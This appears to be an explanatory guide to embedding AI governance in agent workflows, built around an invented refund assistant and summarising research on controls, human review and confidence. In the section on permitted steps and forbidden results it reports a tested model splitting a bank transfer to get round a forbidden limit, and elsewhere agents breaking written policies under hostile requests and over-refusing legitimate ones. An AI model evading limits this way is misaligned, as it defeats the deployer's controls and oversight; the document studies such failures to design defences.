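# Building AI governance into workflows: decision authority, confidence, human review and accountability

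## From written policy to system behaviour

AI governance means keeping an organisation's use of AI within the law and the organisation's own intentions. Most organisations start with a statement of principles, a list of permitted uses and a committee that approves new systems. Written policies depend on people reading and following them, but an AI system that sorts loan applications acts at every step whether or not anyone has read the policy. A second kind of governance therefore applies to the steps themselves. It sets which actions the software can take alone, when a case goes to a person, what users are told about the reliability of an answer, and what record is kept.

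This second kind matters more now that organisations use agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves and use tools to work with files, databases or payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, says that familiar principles like transparency and accountability still apply to agents, but organisations have to translate them into practice. It adds that people cannot continuously watch every agent workflow once there are many.

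### A refund assistant

Take an invented retailer that receives 1,000 refund claims a day. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from the developer that built it. Its assistant reads each claim, looks up the order and recommends an outcome. It also has access to the payment system, so it can send the money. A claim's workflow, the sequence of steps by software and by people that takes it from arrival to outcome, contains eight decision points, where the system or a person picks one of several outcomes:

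1. Is this message a refund claim, and which customer and order does it concern?
2. Is the evidence sufficient, or should the customer send a photograph or receipt?
3. Does the claim fall within the refund terms?
4. How much is due: the full price, part of it, the delivery charge?
5. What is the recommendation: pay or refuse?
6. Does the assistant carry out that recommendation, or does the claim go to a clerk?
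7. Does the money leave now, and to which account?
8. What does the customer learn about the outcome and about how to contest it?

A clerk who joins at point five does so after software has already made four choices. Suppose the customer bought two kettles in a month and the assistant matched the complaint to the wrong order. The clerk sees a €40 case that falls within the terms, and nothing on the screen points to the mistake. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation already contains a series of intermediate decisions, even where a person formally makes the last one.

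### One sentence of policy

Suppose the retailer's policy includes the sentence "a person decides all high-value refunds". That sentence alone does not change how the retailer handles refunds. To make it true, the retailer has to define nearly every word in detail.

"High-value" needs a threshold, say €200. The assistant has to take the claim amount from the order record, because a typing error in the customer's message could put the claim on the wrong side of the threshold. The threshold also needs a unit, such as a single claim or a whole order. If it applies to single claims, a customer could claim three €190 items from one order, €570 in total, without any of the claims counting as high-value.

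A policy that a clerk reviews all claims applies at night, on holidays and during software failures. If no clerk is on duty, the claim has to wait. Some systems treat a day without a response as consent, which violates the policy for every claim that times out.

"Decides" is the word in the rule most likely to be implemented wrongly, because it covers refusals as well as payments. The rule has to apply at point six, where it catches both. The obvious implementation, blocking any payment above €200 until a clerk approves it, would still let the assistant refuse a €900 claim by itself, because a refused claim never reaches the payment step.

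The retailer could put the rule into the assistant's instructions, the text that sets out how the AI model should behave. IMDA lists instructions and controls as separate components of an agent. Instructions influence what the model attempts, whereas controls such as access limits and human approvals restrict what it can do. A €200 limit in the payment software is a runtime rule, meaning that ordinary code enforces it outside the model, so it holds even when the model misreads its instructions.

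The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) sets out what a person needs to supervise an automated decision system. The task description should state that operators may override the system. Each shift should have a maximum workload, and operators should do no other work while they supervise. The override button should be easy to reach, and the organisation should record and analyse every override. Operators should also be able to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS offers the list for self-assessment rather than as a compliance test, and gives no measurements of how much each item helps. The list is useful because someone can check whether each item is in place, such as a workload limit.

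The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on the checklist, says such projects become fragile when a governance document puts a person in the loop but the real workflow gives that person little time. The retailer can calculate the review time in advance. If 50 of the 1,000 daily claims exceed €200 and a proper review takes six minutes, a clerk needs five hours a day. If the retailer has budgeted one hour, the clerk can properly review only ten of those claims, and the retailer should not expect real decisions on the rest.

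### Where the person stands

Many policies use the phrase "human in the loop", but writers mean incompatible things by it. The definition from the EU's expert group on AI, given in *Human Agency and Oversight*, requires the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considers neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, use the phrase for a system that does the task by itself and escalates exceptions. At the retailer, a clerk would review 1,000 claims a day under the first meaning and perhaps 50 under the second. A policy that requires only "a human in the loop" therefore leaves the amount of human review unclear.

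The term "human in the loop" is mostly unambiguous when it describes a single step instead of a whole system. A human is in the loop at a step if that step cannot finish until a person has acted on it. A human is on the loop if the system proceeds alone while a person watches and can intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly describes the on-the-loop role as that of a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary.

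In other systems, the person remains the main decision-maker and the AI assists. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems labelled "human in the loop" are really of this type, which they call AI-in-the-loop. They contrast a video recommender, which takes corrections from people but chooses the videos itself, with a program that reminds a physician that her patient is diabetic just as she prescribes oral steroids. Without the program, the physician would still be treating the patient. Accuracy is a fair test of the recommender, but the physician's tool should be tested on whether patients do better with it.

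Here is the refund workflow under each arrangement, with human in the loop in both its wide and its narrow form.

| Arrangement | What happens to the claims | Clerks' time, at six minutes a claim | If no clerk acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop on every claim | The assistant prepares each outcome; a clerk confirms or changes it | 100 hours a day | All 1,000 claims wait |
| Human in the loop above €200 | The assistant settles 950 claims; a clerk decides 50 | 5 hours a day | 50 claims wait |
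| Human on the loop | The assistant settles every claim; a clerk watches and can stop a payment or the whole system | One clerk's continuous attention | All 1,000 outcomes take effect |
| Person decides, AI assists | A clerk works through each claim; the assistant finds the order and the relevant terms | Up to 100 hours, less the time saved on searching | No claim moves |

The last column distinguishes the arrangements better than their names do, and it shows which of them can satisfy the retailer's sentence. Human on the loop is weaker because a person could have stopped the €900 refund but nobody decided it. The arrangement in the first row has a different weakness. If one clerk handles every claim in an eight-hour day, they have 29 seconds for each and will probably end up confirming whatever appears.

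IMDA divides the same range into four levels, from a human reviewing every action the agent takes to a human only observing it. Its example for the level just below observation is requiring approval for payments above a set amount, which matches the second row of the table. At the observation level, IMDA says people may audit the agent's actions only afterwards. For refunds, that would be weaker oversight than human on the loop, because an auditor cannot stop a payment that has already been made.

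Malmqvist and Barber describe a working example of the arrangement in which a person decides. Planning authorities in the UK must publish application documents and protect the personal information in them, so officers spend much of their time blacking out names and signatures. In a pilot at four authorities, an AI system proposes a title and date for each document, lists the personal information it finds, and marks features such as the north arrow on a site plan. For some checks, ordinary code then tests the AI model's proposal against a fixed rule, such as whether the authority accepts the stated scale. An officer confirms every item before anything takes effect.

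In a controlled trial before the pilot, median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35, and users accepted 92% of the suggestions. The system found 99% of email addresses but only 92% of signatures. An officer who only works down the list of suggestions will miss the other 8% of signatures, because they are not on it. As with the refused refund, confirmation covers only what the system puts forward. The rule that nothing is blacked out without an officer's instruction therefore protects well against blacking out too much but does little to prevent signatures from leaking.

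A deployer can also combine arrangements. Natarajan and colleagues observe that the two types nest inside each other, with automation suiting narrow, well-defined subtasks and the wider task around them needing a person in charge. For example, matching a message to an order is a narrow subtask, but refusing €900 to a customer of ten years is a judgement about the business, and the retailer may want a clerk to be responsible for it from start to finish.

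### Trust and reliance

Putting a clerk at the right step does not determine what the clerk will do there. The terms for describing that behaviour come from research on autopilots and factory controls, and the source usually cited is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as a clerk clicking "accept" or a pilot leaving the autopilot on. The clerk's beliefs about the system, for example that it has been right about broken kettles so far, shape the clerk's trust. That trust shapes an intention to rely on the system or not, which the clerk acts on if circumstances permit.

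Circumstances often keep staff from acting on how much they trust a system. A clerk with 29 seconds per claim may accept recommendations she has little trust in. Another may trust the assistant but bypass it because opening it takes longer than doing the lookup herself. A survey of staff trust in the system is therefore weak evidence of how they use it.

Lee and See open with examples of why more trust in automation is not always better. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Researchers call relying too much on automation misuse and relying too little on it disuse. A campaign to raise trust reduces disuse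 but increases misuse.

Lee and See argue that trust in automation should match what it can do, including how its ability varies from one function to another, which they call functional specificity. For example, an assistant might be excellent on late deliveries and poor on claims about faulty electronics. A clerk whose trust reflects its average record will check its work on late deliveries too much and its work on electronics claims too little.

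General suspicion does not seem to help either. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which, under one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. This is a single result, and Lee and See call it unexpected, but they connect it with findings that people who trust others readily are also better at predicting who is trustworthy.

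The aim is therefore appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Acceptance rates do not measure this. Suppose the assistant's recommendation to pay or refuse is right on 950 of the 1,000 claims. One team rejects exactly the 50 wrong recommendations and gets every claim right. Another team rejects 50 correct recommendations and gets 900 claims right, fewer than the 950 it would have got right by accepting everything. Both teams accepted 95% of the recommendations. The 92% acceptance rate in the planning trial has the same limitation, because without knowing which suggestions the users rejected, nobody can tell whether they were using good judgement or accepting suggestions out of habit.

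### How often the mechanism is missing

There is little data on how many AI systems have governance of this kind built in. One count comes from remote patient monitoring, where sensors and software track patients at home. In *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, a review accepted for a 2027 journal volume, Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027) examined papers from 2018 to 2026 describing 93 systems. They looked for mechanisms such as oversight, override, audit and safety limits, and did not count data protection alone as governance of the system's decisions. In 24 of the 93 papers, they found either no identifiable mechanism or too little information to tell.

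Of the 67 systems that only analyse, alert or recommend, leaving action to people, 20 (29.9%) fell into the undocumented group, compared with 1 of the 14 that prepare or trigger an action under human authorisation and 2 of the 8 that act without immediate confirmation. The last two groups are small, and three more undocumented systems among the 14 would have made their rate about the same as that of the 67. Ragusa and colleagues describe the result as a gap in readiness and reporting, since a paper can omit a safeguard that the prototype has.

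Still, the pattern is what one would expect if designers of advisory systems regard the doctor as the safeguard and see nothing further to specify. Whether the doctor is a safeguard depends on how much they rely on the system. The EDPS notes that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it (automation bias), the process is in effect automated, and it advises deployers to presume this wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations. Advisory systems are also the ones that reach patients, as all four systems in the review that had come into sustained use were advisory.

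The retailer is in the same position if it removes the assistant's access to payments and does nothing else. It still has to settle who decides at each of the eight points and what enforces that authority. It also needs a way to tell clerks and customers when a recommendation is doubtful, and rules for when a person steps in and how much time and information that person gets. Finally, it has to settle who answers for a wrong €900 refund, and from what record.

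## Setting what the system may do without asking

Before the retailer can say who decides at each of its eight decision points, it needs to know everything the assistant could do there. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions make possible, from its autonomy, its freedom to choose among them. An assistant that can read order records but change nothing has a small action-space even if it plans every search itself. Decision authority, what the system may do at a decision point without asking anyone, depends on both.

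### Rating the actions

The deployer starts by listing the actions the system could take, rather than its tools, because a retailer's payment tool can refund €15 to the card used for a purchase or send €900 to an account the retailer has never dealt with. For each action, the deployer asks how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, whether the action has effects outside the organisation, and how easily a person could check it. The deployer then uses the answers to assign the action to one of four tiers: act alone, act and report, ask first, or never.

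| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the retailer undo it? | Leaves the organisation? | Easy to check? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Low | Yes, nothing changes | No | Yes | Act alone |
| Ask the customer for a photograph | Low | Mostly, with an apology | Yes | Yes | Act alone |
| Pay or refuse a claim up to €200 | Up to €200 | A refusal yes, a payment rarely | Yes | Yes, against the order record | Act and report |
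| Pay or refuse a claim above €200 | High | A refusal yes, a payment rarely | Yes | Takes judgement | Ask first |
| Pay into an account other than the one that paid | High, possible fraud | Rarely | Yes | No | Ask first |
| Delete a claim record | High, the evidence is gone | No | No | No | Never |

The worst of the four ratings should usually decide the tier. Deleting a record has no effect outside the company, so an average might allow it, but nobody can restore the record or check afterwards whether the deletion was right. The simplest way to enforce "never" is to give the assistant no tool that deletes records. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a clerk who may approve refunds up to €500 could not authorise the assistant to pay €1,000.

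The third row is the hard one because IMDA counts payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring a person's approval. On a strict reading, every refund would go to a clerk, and the retailer would be back at 100 hours of clerks' work a day. If it requires approval only above €200, it accepts that it will never recover some wrong payments. The cap limits the loss on each claim but does little to limit the total, since 950 claims at up to €200 each could cost €190,000 in a day if every payment were wrong.

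"Act and report" also needs someone to read the reports. If a clerk checks a random 2% of the 950 claims, they will review 19 a day, which takes almost two hours at six minutes each.

Dayos, a Singapore software company whose case IMDA describes, used a similar method when it replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent. It scored each type of ticket by severity, reversibility and how realistic it was for a person to review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos can audit the password resets afterwards because every action in that tier is reversible. The retailer cannot rely on the same reasoning for payments. The case study reports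 a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for any tier.

### Instructions, checking models and rules in code

The table of tiers is only a written policy until something enforces it. The retailer can put a limit in the model's instructions, have a second model check the first, or write a runtime rule in code.

An instruction can express any rule that fits in a sentence, including "pay at most €200" and "be fair to the claimant", and the model follows it most of the time. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 broke such rules in simulated business software. The policies included spending limits, access only to one's own records, and approval by two people, and another model wrote requests designed to provoke violations. With the policy in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 still carried out a forbidden action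 in 13% to 15% of these episodes, depending on the test set, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Every forbidden action used a tool that the policy allowed. The violation lay in the amount, the record or the circumstances, so a list of permitted tools would have caught none of them.

These requests were hostile, so the retailer should not expect one in seven ordinary refunds to break its policy. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested an agent on a public benchmark with simulated customers and no attacker. The agent ran on Gemma 4, a much smaller open model, with the policy in its instructions. In the airline part of the benchmark, 66.3% of the calls that changed a booking or other record broke the policy. In the online shop, 30.8% did.

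The airline figure falls to 36.8% if one customer confirmation can cover a batch of changes, so more than two-fifths of the apparent violations depended on the reading of a single clause. Anyone who writes "confirm with the customer before making changes" should specify whether one confirmation can cover several changes before measuring the agent's compliance.

A checking model reads each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it. It can apply any policy a person can put into words and use the whole conversation as evidence. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) argues that compliance often depends on the dialogue, such as whether the customer explicitly agreed to a change. Its checker also explains how to fix the problem, and it caught more violations with fewer blocks than guards that look only at the details of the proposed action.

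A checking model makes the same kind of mistakes as the model it checks. In tests by Shang and colleagues, one off-the-shelf checker, GPT-6-luna, let violations through in 16.6% of hostile episodes, compared with 14.8% when Claude Sonnet 5 policed itself on the same test set. A 14-billion-parameter model that the team trained for the job reduced this to 8.2% but blocked 7.5% of legitimate episodes. These checkers judged calls from an agent that had never seen the policy, so the figures measure only the checker's error. A deployer who also gives the agent the policy might do better.

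The trained checker was more useful for finding doubtful cases. Instead of blocking a call, it could give a milder response, such as a request for verification. Counting both blocks and milder responses, it flagged about 97% of the forbidden calls and 5% of the permitted ones. A retailer could therefore send flagged refunds to a clerk instead of refusing them outright. The checks would also slow the system down. When Yu, Kim and Choi rebuilt the *PolicyGuard* checker, their airline simulations took 74% longer.

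A runtime rule in code can test only what the software has on record, such as the tool, the amount, the account and earlier events. Given the same record, it gives the same answer every time. For NOMOS, Yu and colleagues had a model translate the written policy into rules, and ordinary code then checked every tool call against them. Some rules forbid a call while a condition holds, and others block it until a condition holds. The two kinds differ when a fact is missing. If the amount field is empty, "Block the payment if the amount exceeds €200" lets the payment through, while "Pay only if the order record shows €200 or less" stops it.

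The code also accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent cannot unlock a payment by stating that a manager has approved it.

With these rules in place, the violation rate fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353, but it completed its tasks more reliably than before. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) offers an explanation for such gains. When software accepts a forbidden change without raising an error, the change can corrupt the records so badly that the agent can no longer finish the task correctly. Blocking the change prevents this.

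Checks in code have worked best where the policy requires an approval. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that recommend responses to security incidents. Models from different providers broke the same written policy at different rates, and a check in code brought all the rates close to zero. Every violation in the test was a missing approval, which code can detect easily.

When a rule is enforced in code, any mistake in it is applied every time. In the NOMOS work, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so no conversation could begin. A telecoms policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, and would have refused 47 of the 49 requests in successful conversations. Automatic checks found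 structural faults in 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the shop rules.

Yu and colleagues caught the telecoms mistake by running the rule on recorded conversations, and the retailer can do the same with last month's claims before it switches a rule on.

Even a sound rule can block a lot of legitimate work. In a simulated office that used the chat software Slack, a stricter rule set cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 attempts to none. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because ordinary work often requires acting on a name or address the agent has found by reading. A rule that refunds go only to the original card would likewise block a refund to a customer whose card has expired.

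### What code cannot decide

A spending cap belongs in code because the payment request already contains the amount, the threshold is a number, and any two clerks would reach the same answer. An instruction such as "Be fair to the claimant" has none of these properties. Suppose the refund terms allow 30 days, and two customers each return a faulty kettle after 33 days, one because she forgot and one because he was in hospital. Code can count the days, but deciding whether the hospital stay should matter takes judgement, and two conscientious clerks might disagree.

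The retailer can write some parts of fairness into code, such as a rule that every refusal must cite a clause of the refund terms. But the assistant could follow that rule and still treat the second customer badly. IMDA recommends fixed rules for higher-risk actions but accepts that checks by a model can work better for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content.

Code is also of little use when the deciding fact is in a system it cannot read. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look valid and have the user's consent but break policy because of facts the agent cannot see. For example, the fraud team may have frozen a customer's account in its own database. The assistant cannot discover the freeze by being more careful, so the retailer has to connect that database to the check.

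Code can make sure that a person answers a question of judgement. *Instructional Governance by Design* (Dickey, 2026) describes teaching tools at Purdue University in the United States that work this way. One of them, BoilerTAI, drafts replies to students' questions on course discussion forums. Because students tend to treat a reply from staff as official guidance, staff review each draft, edit it or ask for another, and approve it before any student sees it. The software only has to block drafts that staff have not approved, so the university does not have to define a good explanation in code.

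A related tool, BoilerSketch, draws diagrams of computing concepts, and teaching assistants check them before use. A diagram can look authoritative while containing a subtle misconception, so Dickey thinks this supervision best suits routine topics, where staff can judge a drawing quickly. Such topics correspond to the "easy to check" column of the refund table.

Another tool in the same collection, Owlgorithm, needs no approval step. It asks students questions about code they have already submitted, and a poor question does limited damage because the students do the reasoning. Dickey's paper is a design argument and does not report how many errors staff catch. Approval before publication guarantees that a person had the chance to stop a bad answer, but not that they read it carefully.

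The retailer could handle refusals above €200 in the same way. The assistant drafts the letter, and only a clerk's account can send it.

### Checking at the point of effect

A rule in code holds only if every route to the action passes through it. Suppose the €200 check is in the program that displays claims to clerks, but the assistant can also call the bank's payment service directly. The assistant can then bypass the check, even if the check itself works correctly. It is safer to put checks where the system affects the outside world, such as where it makes a payment, writes to a database or sends an email.

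The assistant never holds the key to the bank account. It sends a request to a small payment service that does. The service looks up the amount in the order record, compares it with the limit, and then pays or refuses. The same check applies even if the assistant has misread its instructions or a customer has tricked it.

IMDA gives the example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the HR director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The hardware also keeps salaries and bank details from the agent, which works with reference numbers instead and so has no sensitive data to leak.

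*Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) treats this design mathematically, with computer-checked proofs. In its model, a program can do any calculation, but it must issue a request to use memory, query an AI model or call an external tool. A wrapper around the program intercepts each request and checks trust and permission, among other things. If the checks pass, the wrapper carries out the request and records it. If a check fails, the program stops making progress.

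McCann proves two main results. The first, safety, is that no effect takes place without prior permission, whatever the program does. The second, which he calls semantic transparency, is that a program produces the same result with the wrapper as without it if the checks permit everything the program requests. He also shows that filtering a program's outputs cannot guarantee safety, because a filter changes what comes back from an action without preventing the action. For example, filtering rude words out of an agent's messages does not stop the agent from sending money.

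McCann concludes that governance and capability are independent, but in the Slack test, rules removed most of the agent's usefulness. Both can be true because the transparency theorem covers only runs in which every check succeeds. Rules make an agent less useful when they refuse legitimate requests, and the theorem does not apply to those requests.

The proofs have other limits too. They concern an abstract model, which McCann connects to working software by testing, with more than 70,000 random sequences of requests and no disagreement. Someone still has to build a runtime that sends every effect through the wrapper. The checks are structural. They look at the kind of request and the permissions of whoever makes it, and McCann states that they do not attempt to decide whether a program is correct. At the retailer, the proof would support the claim that no payment leaves without a check,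 but it would not show that a permitted €150 refund was owed to that customer. A refund desk would also need a program that doesn't stall without a message when a check fails. The NOMOS code returns an error that names the broken rule, so the agent can try something else.

### Singapore's framework

The most detailed official guidance on these choices comes from Singapore. Its digital development ministry, in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), announced IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May with feedback from more than 60 companies and a set of case studies. The framework is guidance for organisations and has four dimensions:

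- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The deployer decides whether an agent suits the task at all, then limits its tools, its data and the damage it could do.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** The deployer assigns responsibilities inside the company and with suppliers, and chooses the points at which a person must approve.
- **Implement technical controls and processes.** This covers controls during development, tests before launch, and a gradual rollout with monitoring.
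- **Enable end-user responsibility.** Users learn what the agent can do and what remains their own job, and they keep up the skills to do the work without it.

Under the second dimension, IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, and behaviour that is unusual for the agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also add their own checkpoints. If the approval system fails or the supervisor cannot be reached, the agent should treat the answer as no.

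The refund table lacks a checkpoint for unusual behaviour. A €120 claim falls in "act and report", but if it is the customer's ninth this month, a clerk should probably look at it.

IMDA prefers to set limits through fixed rules at the system level rather than instructions in a prompt. If an agent must not use a tool, the deployer should make the tool unavailable, and if it must follow a procedure, the deployer should build the sequence into the workflow. Where a limit is less dependable, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review. Measurements by Shang and colleagues and by Yu, Kim and Choi, both published after version 1.5, support this preference, though a rule in code needs testing as much as a model does.

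The framework's example of graded authority is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, it reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. It also asks before running a shell command (a direct instruction to the operating system), but that approval is permanent for the project or command. Network requests need approval as well, and users can set rules to allow, ask about or deny each external tool.

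Tencent lets users loosen these settings on low-risk projects, partly because people who face constant requests stop reading them. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for a decision.

How long an approval lasts matters as much as the request for it. A permanent approval moves a command from "ask first" to "act alone" with one click, and shell commands can do far more damage than most file edits. Tencent's CodeBuddy compensates with a monitor that looks for suspicious commands and asks again even if the user has already approved the pattern. For example, it can ask for new approval if a command the developer approved for downloading documentation later also writes an unexpected file. The NOMOS code is stricter and requires a new confirmation for each attempt at a change, including retries. The stricter rule seems right for refunds, because a clerk who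 approves one €300 payment has not agreed to a second one after a timeout.

### Permitted steps, forbidden results

The checks described so far apply to one action at a time, but a series of permitted actions can add up to something the policy forbids, as with the three €190 claims on one order.

Agents sometimes split a transaction to get round a limit without being asked to. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports tests of two older open models that were limited to $1,000 per bank transfer and explicitly forbidden to split transfers to get round the limit. When one model could only chat, it refused a $2,000 request and cited the limit. When it had a transfer tool, it announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice, though nobody had asked it to evade the rule. Across the tests with tools, the rate of attempted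 or completed violations reached 85% for one type of request. Newer models may do better, but a check on single transfers would have approved both payments whichever model sent them.

Applying the payment limit to a running total prevents several small payments from together exceeding it without human review. Let *a* be the payment that the assistant proposes, *S* the sum already paid to the customer in the past 30 days and *L* the limit. The payment service pays without review only if *S* + *a* ≤ *L*. With *L* at €200, the first €190 refund goes through, and the second goes to a clerk because the total would be €380. The service has to reserve the amount in the same step as the check. Otherwise two simultaneous requests could both be checked while *S* is still zero, and both could succeed.

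The retailer also has to choose what to add up. A total per order misses a customer with many orders, and a total per customer misses a fraudster with many accounts. A total for the whole day, like Terminal 3's ceiling on payroll, doesn't specifically catch either, but it limits the €190,000 loss from a general malfunction.

A total covers only what the deployer thought to count. Suppose the assistant may send a replacement worth up to €200 and may also refund up to €200. A customer with one broken kettle could receive both, and a total of payments would miss this unless it included the replacement's price. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) treats such cases as a distinct class of failure and argues that checks at isolated points cannot catch them, however good each check is. The alternative is to judge each action in light of the whole history. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026)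 defines a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed action and the shared state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. By that definition, an ordinary access permission is a policy that ignores the path. To apply the definition to refunds, someone still has to write the function.

A sequence can also go wrong because a step is missing, for instance when the assistant refuses a claim without asking for the photograph. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turned each written policy into a map of the required steps. After each customer message, a checking model uses the map to give the agent the remaining steps. On the same customer-service benchmark that the NOMOS work used, the share of tasks an agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. The gain was largest in telecoms, where the procedures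 have the most steps.

Yu, Kim and Choi found that two rules can each pass every check and still block each other permanently, because each forbids the action that would satisfy the other. The retailer therefore has to test its rules together.

Some forbidden results can't be prevented by having code block a single step. Suppose the assistant refuses claims written in poor German twice as often as other claims, and each refusal cites a valid clause. The retailer can detect the pattern only by comparing outcomes across hundreds of claims, after the refusal letters have been sent.

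## Estimating how likely the system is to be right

Rules in code can stop a €900 refund from being paid without a clerk's involvement, but they do not show which of the other 950 claims the assistant got wrong. To find those, the retailer would like a confidence figure beside each recommendation, a number or phrase stating how likely it is to be right. With a good figure, the retailer could choose which claims a clerk should see.

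By default, language models do not provide an estimate of how likely their answers are to be right. The deployer can calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it generates, ask the model for one, or give the model the same claim several times and compare its answers.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every candidate before picking one. If the assistant answers "refuse" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.9, the retailer can use 0.9 as the confidence. For longer answers, software usually averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities. However, the deployer needs access to them, which most commercial interfaces do not provide, as Matsnev notes in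 *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026).

Token probabilities mislead when there are many ways to say the same thing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model that splits its probability among these answers looks unsure of the fact, even though all three state the same fact. One solution is to show the model its own answer and measure the probability it assigns to the word "True".

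The retailer can prompt any model to end each recommendation with a number from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be right, which adds one line of output. But the model generates that number as text, like the rest of the answer, and it may not reflect the calculation that led to the recommendation. Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers, and that the number shifts with the wording of the question and the user's apparent preferences. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and finds that no way of asking works best everywhere, so the retailer should test the exact prompt it plans to use.

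To measure agreement, the retailer runs the model on the same claim ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If eight runs recommend paying, the confidence is 80%. When the answers are free text, software first has to group those with the same meaning. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and an agent that takes ten steps would need 100 runs to get a confidence figure for every step.

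Agreement between runs is misleading when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the assistant has the wrong order on file, all ten runs may recommend the same wrong refund, giving a confidence of 100%. The retailer can safely repeat a recommendation but not an action such as a payment, because ten runs that each send €150 would pay the customer ten times.

### Calibration and discrimination

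A confidence figure is calibrated if answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, Pr(right | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p* the system uses. A calibrated figure may not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose again that the assistant's recommendation is right on 950 of the 1,000 daily claims. If the software printed "95%" beside every claim, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a clerk find the 50 mistakes.

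Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A system that always reports 95% confidence scores 0.5. A system that gave 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one would score 1, although its confidence would be badly calibrated.

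Now suppose the assistant's confidence varies, and the retailer checks a day's recommendations against the correct outcomes.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 686 | 98% | 1 point |
| 95% | 200 | 184 | 92% | 3 points |
| 80% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0 points |
| 60% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each row, or bin:

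ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of claims in the bin, *N* the total, *a* the share that were right and *c* the average confidence in the bin. For the table, this gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.021, so the stated confidence is off by about two percentage points on average.

The table's confidence scores are more useful to a clerk than a constant 95%, even though the constant has a better ECE, at zero. The table's AUROC is about 0.75, and the 100 claims with a confidence of 80% or less contain 20 of the 50 mistakes, while 100 random claims would contain about five. The other 30 mistakes are in claims with a confidence of 95% or more, so a clerk who checks only the doubtful claims will miss most of the mistakes.

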